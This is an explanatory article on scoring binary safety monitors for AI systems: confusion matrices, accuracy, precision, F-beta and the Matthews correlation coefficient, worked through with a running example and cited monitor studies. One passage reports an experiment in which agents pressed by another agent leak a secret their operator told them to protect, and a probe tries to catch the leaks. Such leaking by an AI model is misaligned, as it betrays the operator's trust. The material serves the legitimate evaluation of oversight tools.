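# Classification metrics for a binary safety monitor: precision, F-beta, the Matthews correlation coefficient and the ROC curve

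## The four counts behind every score

A binary safety monitor reads the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system and either flags each case as harmful or lets it pass. To test a monitor, evaluators run it on cases whose true labels they know and count its right and wrong flags and its right and wrong passes. A classification metric summarizes these four counts. Four metrics are widely used for monitors. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The F-beta score is a weighted mean of precision and the share of harmful cases caught. The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the flags and the true labels. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged as the threshold for flagging changes. These metrics can give different impressions of the same monitor, mostly because they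 use the four counts differently.

### Three monitors and a threshold

Some monitors check a user's message before the main model answers. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a classifier of this kind, in which a language model receives a system prompt and a user query and returns 1 to block the query or 0 to pass it. Classifiers built like Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, begin their output with the word "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026) turns that word into a score using the probability the model gave it. The score is that probability if the word is "unsafe" and one minus that probability if the word is "safe", so "safe" with probability 0.9 gives a score of 0.1.

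An activation probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's hidden states instead of on text. These hidden states, or activations, are the internal numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) applies probes to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive because the model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe.

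The third kind of monitor is a language model that reads the transcript of an agent, which is a model that acts through software tools. OpenAI runs one on its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), this monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to review the agent's tool use and reasoning after each session ends, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers.

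Many monitors compute a score and flag a case if the score is at or above a threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) defines a guardrail probe this way. Lowering the threshold can only turn passes into flags, so the monitor catches at least as many harmful cases and raises at least as many false alarms. A judge that returns only 1 or 0 has no threshold to adjust, but its operator can still shift its verdicts by rewording the system prompt, since each wording gives a different classifier.

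### The confusion matrix

By the usual convention a positive is a case that is truly harmful, and a flag is the monitor's claim that a case is positive. Each case then falls into one of four groups:

- A true positive (TP) is a harmful case that the monitor flags.
- A false negative (FN) is a harmful case that it misses.
- A false positive (FP) is a harmless case that it flags.
- A true negative (TN) is a harmless case that it passes.

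The confusion matrix is the two-by-two table of these counts at one threshold. For example, a monitor might read 10,000 transcripts, 100 of them harmful, and flag 80 of the harmful ones and 198 of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | TP = 80 | FN = 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | FP = 198 | TN = 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

False positives are often mundane. *Clio* (2024), an Anthropic paper about a tool that groups conversations by topic, lists several kinds of conversation that the company's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged: requests for résumé help, programming questions that touched on security, and talk about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

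The definition of a positive uses the word "truly", but in practice an annotator's label stands in for the truth. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a prompt classifier, reports a manual check of a subset of that classifier's errors on five benchmarks. A substantial share of those errors came from labels that were ambiguous or arguably wrong. The classifier had good reason to flag some of the prompts that counted as false positives because the benchmark had marked them safe. The counts in a confusion matrix are only as accurate as the labels, which are assumed to be correct in the running example.

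### Rates within each row

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all cases that are truly harmful. Here it is (TP + FN)/total = 100/10,000 = 0.01. It depends on the set of cases, not the monitor, and varies widely between test sets. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a benign counterpart, so its prevalence is 0.5 by design.

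Two rates describe the monitor itself, one for each row of the table.

Recall = TP/(TP + FN) = 80/100 = 0.80

False positive rate = FP/(FP + TN) = 198/9,900 = 0.02

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Recall is also called the true positive rate, and medical writers call it sensitivity. The miss rate is one minus recall, here 0.20. The false positive rate is also called the false alarm rate, and specificity is one minus that rate, here 0.98. Yang and colleagues report the miss rate and the false alarm rate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* reports the miss rate as "risk" and specificity as "utility".

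The denominator is worth checking whenever one of these names appears. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from agent safety monitors fell on safe trajectories (a trajectory is the record of an agent's steps), and called this a high false positive rate. But they divided by the number of alarms, not the number of safe trajectories, so the figure is one minus precision. In the running example, one minus precision is 198/278, or 0.71, while the false positive rate is 0.02, so anyone who confused the two would badly misjudge the monitor.

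### Why accuracy fails

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct:

Accuracy = (TP + TN)/(TP + FN + FP + TN) = 9,782/10,000 = 0.978

A monitor that never flags anything is useless, but it has a higher accuracy than the monitor above, which catches four harmful transcripts in five. The useless monitor gets all 9,900 harmless transcripts right and all 100 harmful ones wrong, for an accuracy of 0.990.

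Relative to a monitor that never flags, each true positive adds one correct verdict and each false positive removes one, so the number of correct verdicts changes by TP − FP = 80 − 198 = −118. A monitor is therefore more accurate than one that never flags only if more than half of its flags are correct. Even if this monitor caught all 100 harmful transcripts with the same 198 false alarms, its accuracy would be 0.980, still below the 0.990 from never flagging.

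Accuracy also equals prevalence times recall plus (1 − prevalence) times specificity, which here is 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.98. Recall gets only one per cent of the weight, although it is the quantity most people buy a safety monitor for. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give a similar example, also with 100 positives in 10,000 cases. Their model also catches 80 positives, but it has 495 false positives and an accuracy of 0.949, against 0.990 for the rule that never predicts a positive. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) likewise warns that when most records are harmless, correct negatives can keep a risk predictor's accuracy high even if it misses substantial risk.

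Accuracy is a sensible summary when the classes are balanced and the two kinds of error are about equally bad. Deployed safety monitors will seldom meet either condition. A monitor that never flags anything scores only 0.5 on an evenly split test set, like that of Yang and colleagues, but it scores much higher when harm is rare. Accuracy also counts a missed harm and a false alarm equally, even when one is much worse than the other.

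### Which class is positive

Applying any of the formulas requires first choosing which class to call positive. In most work on monitors, the positive class is the harmful one. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), for instance, treats "unsafe" as the positive class, and Yang and colleagues treat misbehaviour as positive.

Yan and colleagues do the reverse because they are looking for safe trajectories. They want to pick out the false alarms among the monitor's alarms so that human reviewers can clear those first. Their technique learns from a few labelled positives and a large unlabelled remainder. The labelled positives are safe trajectories that the monitor passed, which are the monitor's true negatives. The positives they hope to find are safe trajectories that the monitor flagged, which are its false positives.

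Relabelling the running example in this way swaps TP with TN and FN with FP. The monitor now has 9,702 true positives, 198 false negatives, 20 false positives and 80 true negatives. Its recall rises from 0.80 to 0.98 and its false positive rate from 0.02 to 0.20, although its verdicts are the same. Accuracy stays at 0.978 because it treats the two classes alike. In one table from Baygin and colleagues, the F1 score, the version of F-beta that weights precision and recall equally, goes from 0.727 to 0.984 when the other class becomes the positive one. Readers who see a very high recall or F1 in a paper on monitors should check which class it treats as positive.

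### What counts as one case

The other early choice is whether the monitor judges single messages, single actions or whole transcripts. The four counts differ for each unit.

When a monitor scores every action and an operator flags a transcript if any action in it is flagged, the false positive rate per transcript rises with the number of actions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the probability of at least one alarm on a harmless task as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where n is the number of opportunities for an alarm and p is the probability of an alarm at each, independent of the others. With p = 0.05, this is 22.6% for five opportunities, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. If the running example's 0.02 were a rate per message and every transcript had twenty messages, about 33% of the harmless transcripts would contain a flag under independence, producing roughly 3,290 false positives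 instead of 198.

Real alarms are not independent, and without that assumption Gao can say only that the rate per task lies somewhere between p and n times p (or 1, if n times p is larger). Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured the rate in experiments where one agent presses another, for up to 20 rounds, to reveal a secret that its operator has told it to protect. A probe reads the second agent's activations just before each model call produces any output, with a threshold set to flag 5% of calls in benign control episodes. Episodes in which the agent refused throughout had a median of 23 calls. If flags had been independent at the 5% rate, about 69% of those episodes would have had at least one. In fact 59% did, because flags tended to cluster in the same episodes. A monitor that stopped the agent at every flag would have halted more than half of the episodes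 in which nothing went wrong.

The catch rate also depends on whether we count calls or episodes. At the 5% threshold, Raghav's probe caught 31 of the 38 leaking calls, or 82%. When he tightened the threshold until only about one refusing episode in twenty contained a flag, the probe caught 26% of leaking episodes by the first leak. Prevalence changes too. In the same test data, 38 of the 1,825 scored calls were leaks, about 2%, while 38 of the 89 episodes in which the other agent pressed for the secret contained a leak, about 43%.

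The sensible unit to count is the one a flag acts on. If each flag sends a single call to a reviewer, the flag rate per call measures the reviewer's workload. If a flag halts the agent, the relevant figure is the number of episodes with at least one flag. A count by transcript can still mislead, because it records a true positive when the monitor flags a harmless step in a transcript that is harmful elsewhere. In the running example, the unit is the whole transcript, and each transcript gets one verdict.

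### Where the rival views part

People who accept the same table of four counts can still disagree about how to score it.

The scores differ in whether they count true negatives, the harmless transcripts that the monitor correctly passed. One reason to leave them out is that the 9,702 true negatives here are mostly easy cases, and anyone can add more by padding the test set with innocuous transcripts. But they also represent users whom the monitor left alone. A score that ignores them is the same whether the 198 false alarms came from 9,900 harmless transcripts or from 300.

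They disagree about whether to judge a monitor at one threshold or at all of them. Gao argues that an operator deploys a particular threshold, so an average over thresholds nobody will use is irrelevant. The opposing argument is that anyone can change a threshold, so a comparison at one threshold may reflect that choice more than the quality of the detector. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* found that routine updates to a language model shifted a probe's false positive rate at its fixed threshold, while the area under the ROC curve, which covers all thresholds, changed little.

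How to weigh misses against false alarms depends on values as much as statistics. Yang and colleagues describe each miss as a potential risk and warn that too many false alarms can overwhelm the people who oversee the system. *TWGuard* reports from field deployment that false positives degrade the user's experience and raise maintenance costs. The table counts 198 false alarms and 20 missed transcripts, but it can't determine how many false alarms would be acceptable for catching one of those missed transcripts.

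The last dispute is over whether a score may depend on prevalence. Recall and the false positive rate each use a single row of the table, so they don't change with prevalence as long as the monitor treats harmful and harmless cases as before. Accuracy and precision combine the rows and do change with prevalence, which makes it harder for researchers to compare results across test sets. But an operator who has to work through the flags from real traffic may want a score that reflects the prevalence in that traffic.

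## Precision and the F-beta score: judging a monitor by its flags and its misses

An operator who has to work through a monitor's flags wants to know how many of them are worth opening. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, answers that:

Precision = TP/(TP + FP) = 80/278 = 0.288

A reviewer in the running example opens about three and a half flagged transcripts for each harmful one. The same monitor's recall is 0.80.

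Many researchers judge a monitor by precision and recall alone, for good reasons. Reviewers see only the flagged transcripts, so precision determines how much of their time goes to harmful ones. The harm that a monitor fails to prevent comes from its misses, which lower recall. Neither metric depends on how many harmless transcripts the monitor correctly passes. Suppose evaluators added 90,000 harmless transcripts and the monitor passed them all. Accuracy would rise from 0.978 to 0.998 and the false positive rate would fall from 0.02 to 0.002. Precision and recall would not change, because reviewers would face the same 278 flags and the same 20 harmful transcripts would get through.

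The two measures come from information retrieval, the study of search systems, where the same reasoning applies even more strongly. For any query, a search engine correctly leaves out nearly every document it holds, and nobody wants to give it credit for that. Precision is also practical because it needs labels only for the flagged cases. A team that has reviewed all 278 flags can calculate the monitor's precision without reading any of the 9,722 transcripts that the monitor passed. Recall is harder to measure because the misses are somewhere among those 9,722.

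Precision and recall are each easy to inflate alone. A monitor that flags only the most blatant transcript can have a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.01, while flagging everything gives a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.01. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so most comparisons between monitors involve a trade-off between the two. The F-beta score combines them into one number.

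### Why the mean is harmonic

The ordinary average of precision and recall is a poor summary because the monitor that flags everything would score (0.01 + 1)/2 = 0.505, not far below the running example's 0.544. The F1 score weights precision and recall equally but uses their harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals, which stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. The F1 score is 0.020 for flagging everything and 0.423 for the running example.

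There is also a structural reason for the choice. Precision and recall have the same numerator, TP, and differ only in what they divide it by: the number of flags for precision, the number of harmful cases for recall. Taking the harmonic mean amounts to averaging those two denominators:

F1 = TP/((flags + harmful cases)/2) = 80/((278 + 100)/2) = 80/189 = 0.423

Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2021), in *An interpretable transformation of the F-measure*, report that some researchers question whether the harmonic mean is the right way to combine precision and recall, and whether two such different quantities should be combined at all. They respond by rescaling F1 to F1/(2 − F1), which equals TP/(TP + FP + FN), also known as the threat score. In the running example it is 80/298, or 0.268, meaning that about 27% of the 298 transcripts that were harmful or flagged were both. The rescaled score is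 easier to explain, but it always ranks monitors in the same order as F1.

A stronger defence of the harmonic mean is that rankings based on it meet a set of axioms that any meaningful performance ranking should satisfy. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) found in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* that every F-beta score satisfies these axioms, while the arithmetic and geometric means of precision and recall do not.

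### From the mean to the counts

F-beta generalises F1 by weighting the two reciprocals. Writing b for beta, precision gets the weight 1/(1 + b²) and recall gets b²/(1 + b²):

1/F-beta = [1/(1 + b²)] × (1/precision) + [b²/(1 + b²)] × (1/recall)

Substituting (TP + FP)/TP for the reciprocal of precision and (TP + FN)/TP for the reciprocal of recall gives

1/F-beta = [(TP + FP) + b²(TP + FN)] / [(1 + b²)TP]

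and turning both sides over gives the count form:

F-beta = (1 + b²)TP / [(1 + b²)TP + b²FN + FP]

With b = 0 this is precision, and as b grows it approaches recall. Besides b = 1, the common choices are 2 and 0.5. For the running example:

F1 = 160/(160 + 20 + 198) = 0.423

F2 = 400/(400 + 80 + 198) = 0.590

F0.5 = 100/(100 + 5 + 198) = 0.330

F2 is the highest because this monitor's recall is much better than its precision.

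### What beta weighs

People usually explain beta in words. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide to arguing that an autonomous system is safe, offers F-beta for applications where recall is "β times more important than precision". But F2 counts a miss as four false alarms rather than two, because the multiplier on FN in the count form is b². With 80 catches, the monitor's F2 is 400/678 whether it has 20 misses and 198 false alarms or 19 misses and 202 false alarms. F0.5 counts a miss as a quarter of a false alarm. *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) lists the weights that many scores place on the four outcomes. For F-beta, a miss has b² times the weight of a false alarm, and a true negative has no weight.

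The phrase about importance goes back to C. J. van Rijsbergen, whose 1979 textbook *Information Retrieval* contains the measure that F-beta is derived from. He defined beta as the ratio of recall to precision at which a user would give up a little precision for an equal gain in recall. Differentiating F-beta shows why beta is squared in the formula. The score's sensitivity to precision is proportional to recall², and its sensitivity to recall is proportional to beta² × precision². The two are equal when recall is beta times precision.

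So "twice as important" describes one particular point of balance, and most monitors are somewhere else. In the running example recall is 2.78 times precision. A small gain in precision therefore raises F1 by 7.7 times as much as an equal gain in recall, and it raises F2 by 1.9 times as much. An evaluator who switched to F2 in the belief that recall now counted double would find precision still counting for more. (Equal gains in percentage points are very unequal in transcripts, though. One point of recall is a single extra catch, while one point of precision takes about nine fewer false alarms.)

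The four-to-one weight holds only when TP stays constant. On a fixed test set, a monitor that misses one fewer case also catches one more, which raises the numerator. One extra catch therefore offsets (1 + b²)/F-beta − 1 extra false alarms. For the running monitor, that is 3.7 false alarms under F1 and 7.5 under F2. The number falls to about b², which is 1 for F1 and 4 for F2, only when the score is nearly perfect. The worse the monitor, the more false alarms each extra catch offsets, which is odd for a measure meant to express how bad the two errors are.

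### Beta can decide which monitor wins

A second monitor, more cautious about flagging, reads the same 10,000 transcripts. It flags 29 of the harmful ones and 8 of the harmless ones. Its F1 is 58/137, or 0.423, the same as the first monitor's to three decimals. But it misses 71 harmful transcripts, compared with 20 for the first monitor, and raises 8 false alarms, compared with 198. Which monitor has the higher F-beta score depends on the choice of beta.

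The same pattern can appear in published counts. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) trained language models to flag calls to Lebanon's national suicide-prevention helpline. One task was to identify high-risk callers, meaning those who had spoken of a method, an intent or a plan. The test set had 60 calls, 18 of them high-risk. A model reading English translations caught 16 of the 18 with 6 false alarms, while a model reading the Arabic transcripts caught 12 with 3 false alarms.

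| Monitor | TP | FN | FP | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 80 | 20 | 198 | 0.288 | 0.800 | 0.330 | 0.423 | 0.590 |
| Cautious monitor | 29 | 71 | 8 | 0.784 | 0.290 | 0.585 | 0.423 | 0.332 |
| Helpline, English text | 16 | 2 | 6 | 0.727 | 0.889 | 0.755 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Helpline, Arabic text | 12 | 6 | 3 | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.769 | 0.727 | 0.690 |

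The Arabic model has the higher F0.5 and the English model the higher F1 and F2. (With 18 high-risk calls, the study's own confidence intervals are too wide to tell the two apart.) The 2025 paper by Piérard and colleagues gives the value of beta at which any two classifiers tie. For monitors 1 and 2 tested on the same cases it is

b² = (TP₂ × FP₁ − TP₁ × FP₂) / (TP₁ × FN₂ − TP₂ × FN₁)

For the two helpline models, b² is 24/72, so their ranking reverses at a beta of about 0.58. For the running example and the cautious monitor, it reverses almost exactly at 1. If the formula gives a negative number, one monitor is at least as good on both precision and recall, and it has the higher F-beta score at every beta.

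When more monitors are compared, their ranking changes more often as beta varies. The same paper reanalysed a medical-imaging contest with 16 entries and found that varying beta produced 44 different rankings. At a beta of about 1.5 or higher, the ranking was identical to the ranking by recall alone, so if an organiser had chosen F2 as a compromise, precision would not have affected the ranking.

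Piérard and colleagues propose a neutral value for beta. As beta rises from zero, pairs of classifiers swap places one after another until the ranking by precision has become the ranking by recall. They treat the midpoint, where half the swaps have happened, as the best compromise. It is often some way from 1, the beta that F1 uses. In 53 sets of about 60 image-processing methods each, the midpoint beta ranged from 0.29 to 22.79 and fell between 0.5 and 2 in only 35 sets. Where precision and recall ranked a pair of methods differently, F1 gave the same order as the midpoint beta about 78% of the time on average.

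Rare positives make the problem worse. At a given prevalence p, F-beta ranks monitors by recall/(false positive rate + b²p/(1 − p)), while precision ranks them by recall/false positive rate. If the two rates stay fixed while harm becomes rarer, the term b²p/(1 − p) approaches zero and every F-beta ends up ranking monitors as precision does. At the running example's prevalence, that term is 0.010 for F1 and 0.040 for F2, against a false positive rate of 0.02, so F1 and F2 both still respond to recall.

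The 2026 paper extends the method to other pairs of scores and confirms that the midpoint between precision and recall is always some F-beta, though not in general F1. The midpoint is a reasonable default for the benchmark organiser Piérard and colleagues have in mind, who does not know how readers will use the ranking. It is much less useful to the operator of a safety monitor, because a few new entries in the benchmark can move the midpoint without changing how bad it is to miss a harmful transcript. An operator who has a view on how bad a miss is should choose beta to match it, or state how bad each kind of error is and not use beta.

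### The missing true negatives

The most common complaint about F-beta is that its formula omits TN. In *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, Powers (2015) writes that the measure "is based on a mistake" and that its flawed assumptions make it unsuitable for most uses.

The F-beta formula omits true negatives, but this loses no information when ranking monitors on the same test set. The number of harmless cases is fixed, so every true negative a monitor loses becomes a false positive, which F-beta counts. Lipton, Elkan and Narayanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, note that only two of the four counts can vary independently once the number of actual positives is given. The rest of the complaint is a disagreement about how to weight the errors.

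The answer fails when the test sets differ. If the 198 false alarms came from only 300 harmless transcripts, the example monitor's F1 would still be 0.423, but a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.400. Among 10,000 transcripts, a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.020. The same F1 can describe a useful monitor or one hardly better than no monitor, and the reader needs the prevalence to know which.

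A related objection is that the score depends on which class is positive. The F1 for the harmless class in the running example is 0.989. In *A Review of the F-Measure*, Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) find the focus on a single class inappropriate for general classification problems. A safety monitor is a more specialised case, because operators install it for the sake of one class. Christen and colleagues also hold that a measure should match the objectives of the problem, and they close with alternatives to the F-measure and advice on using it effectively. The asymmetry is defensible where false alarms matter mainly as a burden on reviewers. It is harder to defend where each false alarm blocks a legitimate user, because the operator then also cares how many users are left alone.

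### The score for flagging everything

A monitor that flags every case has no misses. At prevalence p its precision is p and its recall is 1, so

F1 = 2p/(1 + p)

and in general F-beta = (1 + b²)p/(1 + b²p). This baseline climbs quickly.

| Prevalence | F1 for flagging everything | F2 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

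On a benchmark where half the cases are harmful, a monitor that flags every case scores an F1 of 0.67 and an F2 of 0.83. Safety benchmarks are often close to that balance. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 guardrail models on prompts, final answers and reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers. It ranks the models by F1 and calls F1 a reliable indicator of correct safety judgment. Since 46% of its reasoning traces are unsafe, flagging every trace would give an F1 of about 0.63. Six of the 18 models score lower than that on traces. The lowest score is 0.24 and the highest is 0.84.

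Those six models may still be useful. A model that catches a third of the unsafe traces with few false alarms can score below the baseline and still be worth running, whereas nobody could deploy one that blocks everything. The comparison shows how easy it is to get a high F1 when harm is common. Wu and colleagues also define the false positive rate, which would immediately reveal a model that flags everything, because its rate would be 1.

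Defenders of the F-beta score reply that the baseline from flagging everything is not a problem in realistic conditions. At a prevalence of 0.01, it gives an F1 score of about 0.02, which no one would mistake for the score of a good monitor. This is true, but benchmark scores and deployment scores are still on quite different scales.

### Thresholds tuned to F1

Developers often set a monitor's threshold where F1 is highest on some labelled data. Lipton and colleagues showed that, at this threshold, a case's probability of being harmful equals half the best attainable F1. F1 is 2TP divided by the number of flags plus the number of harmful cases. Flagging one more case, which is harmful with probability s, adds 2s to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator. A fraction rises when the ratio of the additions exceeds its present value, so the extra flag helps only if 2s is greater than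 F1, or s is greater than F1/2.

If 0.423 were the best F1 the running monitor could reach, flagging every transcript with at least a 21% chance of being harmful (half the best F1) would maximise F1. For F-beta, the threshold is the best score divided by 1 + b², so for a best F2 of 0.590 it would be 12%. Both thresholds assume calibrated scores, which means that among transcripts scored 0.3, about 30% are harmful. If the scores are uncalibrated, developers have to find the best threshold by testing different ones on labelled cases.

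The threshold that maximises expected F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it can't exceed 0.5. A monitor whose best F1 is 0.9 should flag at 0.45, and one whose best is 0.2 should flag at 0.10, so the weaker monitor flags less probable cases. If the scores carry no information, flagging everything maximises expected F1, whatever the prevalence. Whether to flag a case also depends on the rest of its batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with probability 0.1, which should be flagged if it is the likeliest positive in its batch. In a large batch where every other case has probability 0.5, the threshold is about one-third and the same case should not be flagged. Few operators would want the decision on a transcript to depend on what else came in that day. If they instead fixed how much a miss matters relative to a false alarm, the threshold on a calibrated score would not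 change from batch to batch.

The effect is easiest to miss when a system predicts many labels at once and its developers maximise macro-F1, the plain average of the labels' separate F1 scores. Lipton and colleagues tagged biomedical articles with terms from a vocabulary of 26,853 and chose each term's threshold this way. The threshold for "Humans" was 0.458. For "Platypus", a rare term that their model could hardly detect, it was about 0.0002, and the system applied the tag to more than a third of the test documents. This error was hard to see in an average over thousands of terms. A monitor with a separate threshold for each category of harm can fail in the same way, raising false alarms in its rarest categories.

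Small samples add an error in the opposite direction. Even when flagging everything is optimal, a very high threshold can look better on the tuning data if the single top-scored case happens to be positive. In the paper's analysis of an uninformative model, the probability of this error can stay constant as the sample grows, until the sample reaches about (1 − p)/p² cases. At a prevalence of 0.01 that is 9,900 cases, nearly as many as in the running example.

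This is a good reason not to use F1 to choose a monitor's threshold, though it doesn't count against using F1 to compare monitors whose thresholds were chosen on other grounds.

### What one number leaves out

Current work on monitors still relies heavily on F1. In *AgentAuditor*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) built an evaluator that judges whether an agent's record is safe, using reasoning saved from similar past cases. Their headline result is an F1 of 96.3% and an accuracy of 96.1% on R-Judge, an existing benchmark of agent records. Neither figure shows how the errors divide between misses and false alarms. With an F1 of 0.963, precision and recall can each range from 0.929 to 1, one being higher when the other is lower, so the evaluator might miss as many as one unsafe record in fourteen, or none. Neither F1 nor accuracy gives a miss more weight than a false alarm, so anyone who thinks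 misses are worse has to check recall separately.

Ma and colleagues think misses are worse, because an unnecessary review may take a helpline supervisor a few minutes, while missing a high-risk caller could have far more serious consequences. Their measures included macro-F1, here the average of the F1 for callers at risk and the F1 for everyone else. One of their models flagged nobody on the high-risk task and had a macro-F1 of 0.412. Others flagged everybody on a different task, detecting milder suicidal thoughts, and had a macro-F1 of 0.342. They conclude that macro-F1 alone doesn't show which kind of failure occurred.

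The comparison is a little inexact, because 52% of the calls were positive in the milder task and 30% in the high-risk task. The test-set counts allow both failures to be scored on each task. On the milder task, flagging nobody would score 0.324 and flagging everybody 0.342, so the conclusion holds there and the measure barely separates them. On the high-risk task, flagging nobody scores 0.412 and flagging everybody would score 0.231, so the measure does separate them, but it ranks the model that misses every high-risk caller well ahead. F1 for the positive class alone would have given that model zero and a model that flags everybody 0.462.

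Ma and colleagues recommend reporting recall for the positive class and the area under the precision-recall curve alongside any averaged score. Lipton and colleagues had already observed that precision and recall reported separately are more informative than F1 alone. In the running example, precision is 0.288 and recall is 0.80. A reader can compute F1, or F-beta for any other beta, from those two numbers, but can't recover them from the F1 of 0.423 alone.

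## The Matthews correlation coefficient: using all four counts

The running example's F1 of 0.423 would be the same if the monitor's 198 false alarms had come from 300 harmless transcripts instead of 9,900. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) would fall from 0.472 to 0.132, because the formula for MCC includes the true negatives:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

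The measure's most persistent advocates are Davide Chicco and Giuseppe Jurman, who work on machine learning for medical data. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (2020), they argue that all scientific communities should prefer it to accuracy and F1, because a classifier gets a high MCC only if it does well on all four counts, relative to the sizes of the two classes. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023), they make a similar case against the area under the ROC curve.

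### A correlation between two columns

Suppose an evaluator records the test results in two columns, with one row per transcript. The first column has a 1 for a harmful transcript and a 0 for a harmless one, and the second has a 1 for a flag and a 0 for a pass. MCC is the Pearson correlation between these columns, which is their covariance divided by the square root of the product of their variances.

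The covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages. The average of the first column is (TP + FN)/n, or 0.01, where n is the number of transcripts. The average of the second is (TP + FP)/n, or 0.0278. The product of the two entries in a row is 1 only for a true positive, so the average product is TP/n, or 0.008. This gives

Covariance = TP/n − (TP + FN)(TP + FP)/n²

To simplify, write TP/n as TP × n/n² and replace n in the numerator with TP + FN + FP + TN. Every term then cancels except two:

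Covariance = (TP × TN − FP × FN)/n² = (776,160 − 3,960)/100,000,000 = 0.007722

The covariance is the number of harmful transcripts the monitor caught beyond what random flagging would catch on average, divided by the total number of transcripts. Flagging 278 transcripts at random would catch 2.78 harmful ones on average. The monitor caught 80, which is 77.22 more, so the covariance is 77.22/10,000, or 0.007722.

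A column of zeros and ones with average m has variance m(1 − m). For the labels this is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and for the flags it is 0.0278 × 0.9722 = 0.02703. So

MCC = 0.007722/√(0.0099 × 0.02703) = 0.007722/0.01636 = 0.472

Writing the variances in terms of the counts puts n² in the denominator too, so it cancels and leaves the formula at the start of the section.

M. H. Doolittle used the square of the coefficient to rate tornado forecasts in the 1880s. The statistician Udny Yule described the coefficient itself in 1912, and Karl Pearson later named it phi. Machine learning researchers name it after the biochemist Brian Matthews, who used it in 1975 to compare the predicted and observed structure of an enzyme. According to Chicco and Jurman's 2020 paper, Baldi and colleagues proposed it as a standard metric for machine learning in 2000, and the US Food and Drug Administration made it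 the main measure in a project on the quality of genetic data.

### What 1, 0 and −1 mean

An MCC of 1 means every verdict is right, and −1 means every verdict is wrong. The MCC is 0 when TP × TN equals FP × FN, which happens exactly when recall equals the false positive rate. The monitor then flags harmful and harmless transcripts at the same rate, as it would if it flagged at random.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* uses MCC to score software that screens biological sequences and returns "flag" or "no flag" for each fragment. It works through the two extreme cases and explains that the sign depends on whether the correct verdicts outweigh the incorrect ones. This is true only if the two counts of each kind are multiplied, as in the formula, not added. A monitor whose only flag among the 10,000 transcripts was a false alarm would get 9,899 verdicts right and 101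 wrong, yet its MCC would be slightly below zero.

Unlike F1, MCC stays the same when the positive and negative classes are swapped. The swap leaves the numerator unchanged and only reorders the four factors under the square root, so readers can interpret a paper's MCC without checking which class the paper treats as positive.

### Why one weak rate pulls the score down

The claim that a high MCC requires good results throughout the table can be proved from the formula. Besides recall, specificity and precision, it involves the negative predictive value, the share of passes that are correct, which is TN/(TN + FN) = 9,702/9,722 = 0.998 here. Splitting the MCC formula at the minus sign gives

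MCC = √(recall × specificity × precision × negative predictive value) − √(product of one minus each rate)

For the running example this is 0.4745 − 0.0024. The second term is never negative, so MCC can't exceed the first term. Since no rate exceeds 1, MCC can't exceed the square root of the smallest rate either. An MCC of 0.9 therefore guarantees that all four rates are at least 0.81, whereas an F1 of 0.9 guarantees only that precision and recall are at least 0.82. The example monitor's lowest rate is its precision, 0.288, which alone keeps its MCC below 0.54.

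MCC can change greatly with the number of true negatives, even when the other three counts are fixed. With the running example's 80 true positives, 20 misses and 198 false alarms, MCC is −0.377 if the monitor passes no harmless transcripts and approaches 0.480 as the number it passes grows. The effect is largest when there are few harmless transcripts. The running example has 9,702 true negatives, so its MCC is already near the upper limit, and another 90,000 easy ones would raise it only from 0.472 to 0.479. A developer therefore gains little by padding a test set with easy harmless transcripts once harm is rare.

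### The monitor that never flags

MCC is undefined for a monitor that passes everything or flags everything. The monitor's outputs are all the same, so their variance is zero and the formula becomes 0/0. The usual convention is to set MCC to 0 in both cases.

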